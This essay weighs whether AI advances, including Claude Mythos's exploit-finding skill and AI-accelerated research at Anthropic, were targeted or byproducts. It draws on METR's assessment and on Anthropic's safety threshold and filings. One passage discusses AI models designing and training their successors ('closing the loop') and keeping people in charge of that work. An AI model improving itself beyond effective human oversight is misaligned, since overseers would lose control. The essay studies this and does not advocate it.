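1. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is to it.
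2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. It mixes information from the other words into its record of the first word, in proportion to the weights.
4. It repeats this through several layers.

The team trained the larger version of its design in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. The paper also mentions plans to try the design on images, sound and video, so the team foresaw some of its wider use.

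Somebody also had to keep working on neural networks while they were out of fashion. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a small programme, led by Hinton, on how brains and machines learn to perceive. Its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton. The programme was deliberate, but its members mostly wanted to understand learning. It's less clear that the programme was necessary, since LeCun had already built networks at Bell Labs that banks used to read cheques, and in 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was winning image-recognition contests with networks it had trained on graphics chips.

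| Part | What its makers wanted | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Better-looking games | Byproduct, as far as AI is concerned |
| Web text | To inform, amuse or sell to other readers | Byproduct |
| Transformer | Better translation | Narrower use |
| Neural-network research | To understand learning, and sometimes to read cheques | Mostly undirected research |

Video games probably mattered most as a source of money. Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing had paid for specialised AI machines in the 1980s, but neither had millions of customers to pay for a better chip every year or two.

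The labels in the table apply to the period before the AI boom. Nvidia now designs its most important chips for AI, and laboratories no longer rely only on existing text. They also deliberately build practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. Beren (2026), who trains language models, suggests in the avowedly speculative post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* that building enough of these tasks is now the main obstacle to teaching a model a new skill.

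### Laboratories founded to build general AI

Unlike anyone in the table above, DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to build a machine that could do everything. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) describes how Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010 with the mission "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, when the company had no product or revenue. OpenAI followed in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, partly because Elon Musk, one of its founders, feared what Google might do with such a technology.

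OpenAI's leaders bet on size because they thought that larger networks with more training would keep solving problems that looked impossible. The company's programs for the video game Dota 2 had 159 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. Few outside researchers agreed. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Kahn there was no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense, and the computer scientist Ben Recht asked, "Have these guys never heard of the law of diminishing returns?"

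OpenAI's researchers had measured the diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in the same month as Kahn's article, found that a model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the model grows, provided data and computing power don't run short. The error is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size cuts the error by only about 5%, and a model a hundred times as large still has about 70% of the original error. OpenAI was betting that these small gains in prediction would bring large gains in ability. GPT-3, which it released later in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could write passable essays and simple code. Recht was right that returns diminished, but the gains were more useful than he expected. Scale was only part of the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities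 accelerated* finds that progress sped up around 2024 with "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Pursuing the goal was expensive. DeepMind's administrative expenses, including staff and computing, were $746 million in 2018. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but it needed so much money that in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

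Microsoft's purpose was different from OpenAI's. The deal gave Microsoft the first chance to sell what OpenAI developed on the way to general AI, a customer for its data centres, and a reputation that would help it recruit. It did not give Microsoft ownership of any general AI that OpenAI might build. Kahn quotes an analyst who thought the race was partly about being seen as a leader. Judging from Microsoft's accounts, the most explicit programme for general AI looks much like ordinary product development.

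Yudkowsky's view that somebody must aim at the singularity implies that groups aiming at general AI should pull ahead, and to some extent they did. Microsoft's own laboratories had preferred to build aids for human intelligence and had produced nothing as striking as DeepMind's systems. Google had the transformer, the chips and the data, but OpenAI was the first to build a general text model of GPT-3's size. OpenAI could not have done so without the transformer, which came from people working on translation, but it added a willingness to spend a great deal of money before anybody had a product to sell.

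### Skills that nobody trained for

General models sometimes learn things their developers did not aim for. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text and was surprised that the model could still translate a little French. The filter had missed a small amount of French text.

The most important recent example is hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) calls the skill a "step-change" over earlier models. Anthropic said it had not trained the model for this, and its security team described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026). The newsletter article *Claude Mythos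 Preview Raises Security Worries* repeats that the model had no training on security tasks.

Beren doubts that Mythos became good at hacking without being trained for it. He argues that hacking suits direct training almost perfectly, because a computer can easily check whether an attack worked, and that Anthropic had already built test attacks for its safety audits. Mythos also improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, as one would expect if Anthropic had worked on the first two. Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly thought Anthropic had tuned the model to particular tasks, because it was no better at biology than the previous one.

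Anthropic knows how it trained the model and Beren has no inside information, so the company's statement should count for more unless evidence turns up against it. An uneven pattern is consistent with that statement, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and Anthropic had trained Mythos to write code. If the company is right, the hacking skill was a byproduct of deliberate work on a neighbouring skill. Beren describes similar transfer in mathematics, where developers train models on logic puzzles to prepare them for olympiad problems, and the puzzles help a surprising amount.

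The leap may also have been smaller than Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on a range of tests without causing comparable alarm. This is weak evidence about training, since OpenAI could have reached the same level by improving the model generally or by training it on cyber tasks. But it makes it less likely that the skill depended on something peculiar to one company.

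A byproduct can be anticipated. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked AI models' hacking skill since 2023, and called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But people misjudged the pace. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that such abilities were doubling every eight months, shortened that to 4.7 months by February, and then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

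### Mathematics, by specialists and by general models

Developers have trained models specifically to do mathematics, and in 2024 the best results came from systems built for nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days.

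A year later, models that worked in ordinary English did better. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions. OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose training and from letting the model compute for longer on each problem, not from a method made for the olympiad.

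By 2025, a developer of general models could reach this level without a separate programme to build a mathematics machine. The skill was probably only partly a byproduct, however. Beren lists olympiad mathematics among the abilities that laboratories had improved by deliberately training models on tasks a computer can check.

Narrow systems came first in mathematics, but the general models that overtook them did not develop from AlphaProof. This fits poorly with the expectation that general AI would grow out of narrow products.

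### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If a model can acquire a dangerous or transformative ability without warning, a laboratory could produce that ability while aiming at something else. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected cases that seemed to show abilities appearing without warning. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version, about 13 times as large, got about 80%.

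Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way answers are scored. For example, an addition counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its score is then *p*³. Raising *p* from 45% to 93% lifts the score from 9% to 80%, so a skill that roughly doubled seems to appear suddenly. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

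The effect is stronger for longer tasks:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 3 steps | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 12% |
| 98% | 94% | 67% |

This may partly explain Mythos. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that it could complete a whole chain of steps where earlier models managed only some. A modest gain in reliability at each step could have produced this ability.

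Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that a smoother measure often removes the jump, but the jump can still matter. A proof with one wrong line is invalid, and the owner of a computer cares whether an attack succeeds, not how close it came. Later work also found jumps that smoother measures did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tests models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit.

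The dispute is partly about what people measured. A forecaster who tracks reliability at each step, and knows roughly how many steps a task has, could foresee an ability that a forecaster who looks only at finished tasks could not. Nuclear weapons posed a similar problem, because the jump was enormous in explosive power by weight but barely visible in cost. The size of an acceleration also depends on how it is measured. For Mythos Preview, Rathod reports that the rate of improvement on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when the new trend is taken to begin.

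### AI research as a target

The singularity-like part of AI is its use to improve AI. Two laboratories have made this a public goal. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the company's own progress and calls the last stage, when a model can design and train its successor, "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that closing the loop was the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

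In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1%, so even a large improvement to one part of the process can be far from an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic's legal purpose is much vaguer than its plans. Its *Form S-1* (2026) states this purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing of 2 November, says Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, and is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge. Its target is therefore research that AI greatly speeds up but people still direct.

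Anthropic published several measurements of how far it had got:

- **Code.** By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.
- **Running experiments.** Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
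- **Designing experiments.** Two researchers spent a week on an open problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, for about $18,000 in computing.
- **Judgement.** The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier.

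The last two results are weaker than they sound. People chose the supervision problem and wrote its scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In all 129 moments, the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so a model could do well on them and still be a worse researcher overall.

The code figure also overstates the gain in research, as Anthropic itself says. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half thinking and waiting for results, even instant coding can only double the pace of research. Some of the extra code must be for things that were not worth writing before. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argued along these lines that eight times as much code could mean a much smaller gain in research. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's researchers guessed in March that AI made them about four times as productive,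 and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Surveys and lines of code measure effort, whereas a singularity-like effect would appear as faster progress in the models. METR tried to measure that progress from inside the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 people and examining test scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and employee surveys.

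METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's central figure on Anthropic's index was 1.9 times the earlier pace. If that is right, the guess implies that the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one without AI's help.

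There are several reasons for caution:

- Depending on how one analyses the tests, the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9.
- It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw two possible reasons: earlier tests may have understated Anthropic's models, or those models may be less closely tuned to the tests than their rivals are.
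- The tests mostly have clear right answers. Epoch AI had already warned that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

Because parts of the report are redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, though METR had little reason to exaggerate and its staff had not expected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

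Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The argument goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth in capability is therefore the sum of growth in the two.
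2. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of the original growth and has not sped up, the methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty.
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
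4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace needs still more, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from the latest internal models, close to Cotra's figure. But the calculation depends heavily on the third step. Researchers would need far more help than this to double the pace if experiments matter more than labour, and less if labour matters more. The self-reports are also only estimates by people who enjoy using the tools.

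Cotra adds that if the gains compound, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling between two periods isn't enough to establish that, because an explosion, by Tadepalli's definition, requires growth to keep speeding up as the technology advances. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

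### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had written a test for this situation into its safety policy. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a single model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

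The company's account changed quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors or the public |
|---|---|
| August | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | It might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened, and it might soon meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself |
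| 10 November | It had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The August statement was a close call. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the line. According to Zinner, the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers concerned, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the line in July.

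It is sensible to let a company meet a threshold on the basis of what it expects, since the research behind higher test scores is finished before the scores rise. But this also makes the November announcement hard to assess, because the company has not said which future models it means or how much faster it expects progress to become. The company was better placed than any other organisation to make this forecast, but it was also about to sell shares.

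Vinge expected a singularity to surprise even the researchers involved. The admission of 2 November is relevant to that claim. Anthropic had been looking for an acceleration and had written a policy about it, but still did not notice one until it was over. This acceleration was far milder than a singularity, and the surprise ended when somebody looked at the figures again.

### Would the feedback have arisen without anyone seeking it?

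The tools that speed up AI research also have millions of ordinary uses. Anthropic released its programming assistant, Claude Code, in February 2025 to anyone who wrote software. In an earlier trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says that newer tools appear to speed such programmers up. It thinks its new estimate is probably too low, because some programmers now avoid taking part or leave out the tasks on which they most want AI's help.

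An AI laboratory is a software company, so it would use a good programming assistant on its own code even if nobody there had heard of a singularity. Some feedback was therefore almost inevitable. But its effect could have been small, since chip designers had long used each generation of computers to design the next without the runaway progress Hanson looked for.

Customers also pay for the computers. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Usage charges made up 83% of its 2025 revenue. The company has committed more than $530 billion to computing over the next eight to ten years, more than any research funder could have paid. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this as a flywheel, because more revenue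 buys more computing power, which leads to better models and then to more revenue.

There is a good case from these facts that AI-accelerated research is a byproduct of commercial software. People were paying for help with programming, which is also a large part of AI research. The feedback appeared at the company that sold the most popular tool, and the company says it was slow to notice. On this view, "recursive self-improvement" is a grand name for a software firm using its own product. IT之家 mentions sceptics who point out that a prospectus is also an advertisement. Critics had said much the same of OpenAI in 2019, when it temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton told Kahn that the company needed to maintain the illusion "that something world historic is taking place".

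The opposite case is that this is a targeted programme built from byproducts, as the atomic bomb programme was built on an unplanned discovery. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI named general AI as their goal when they had nothing to sell, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. OpenAI has set dates for an automated researcher. Anthropic tests every new model on its ability to speed up AI training, and had agents do research on supervising AI before any customer asked for it. Software companies that merely use their own products don't write policies about what to do when progress doubles. A programme can also make money along the way and still be targeted. In June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying that progress would speed up in the coming years, so the company expected the effect before METR measured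 it.

The targeted and byproduct accounts each fit some steps better than others. Games, web text and translation research supplied the parts but were not aimed at AI that improves itself. Programming assistants were deliberate products with a narrower use. By 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI were openly trying to automate their own research, and at that step they were aiming at the transformative effect itself. The case for targeting is therefore stronger here than for the internet, whose funders never made the mass network their programme goal.

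The aim of automating AI research has probably affected the speed of development more than its direction. If no laboratory had had that aim, some company would still have sold programming assistants, and AI developers would still have used them. They would have had less reason to train models to run experiments, or to use scarce computing power for research agents instead of paying customers. It is hard to say how much slower development would have been. Comparing AI companies that have the same tools but different goals would help. METR's figures, 1.4 for all companies together and 1.9 for Anthropic alone, differ in the direction one would expect if the goal matters. But METR's own explanations for the gap concern the tests, and Anthropic also had early access to its own best models.
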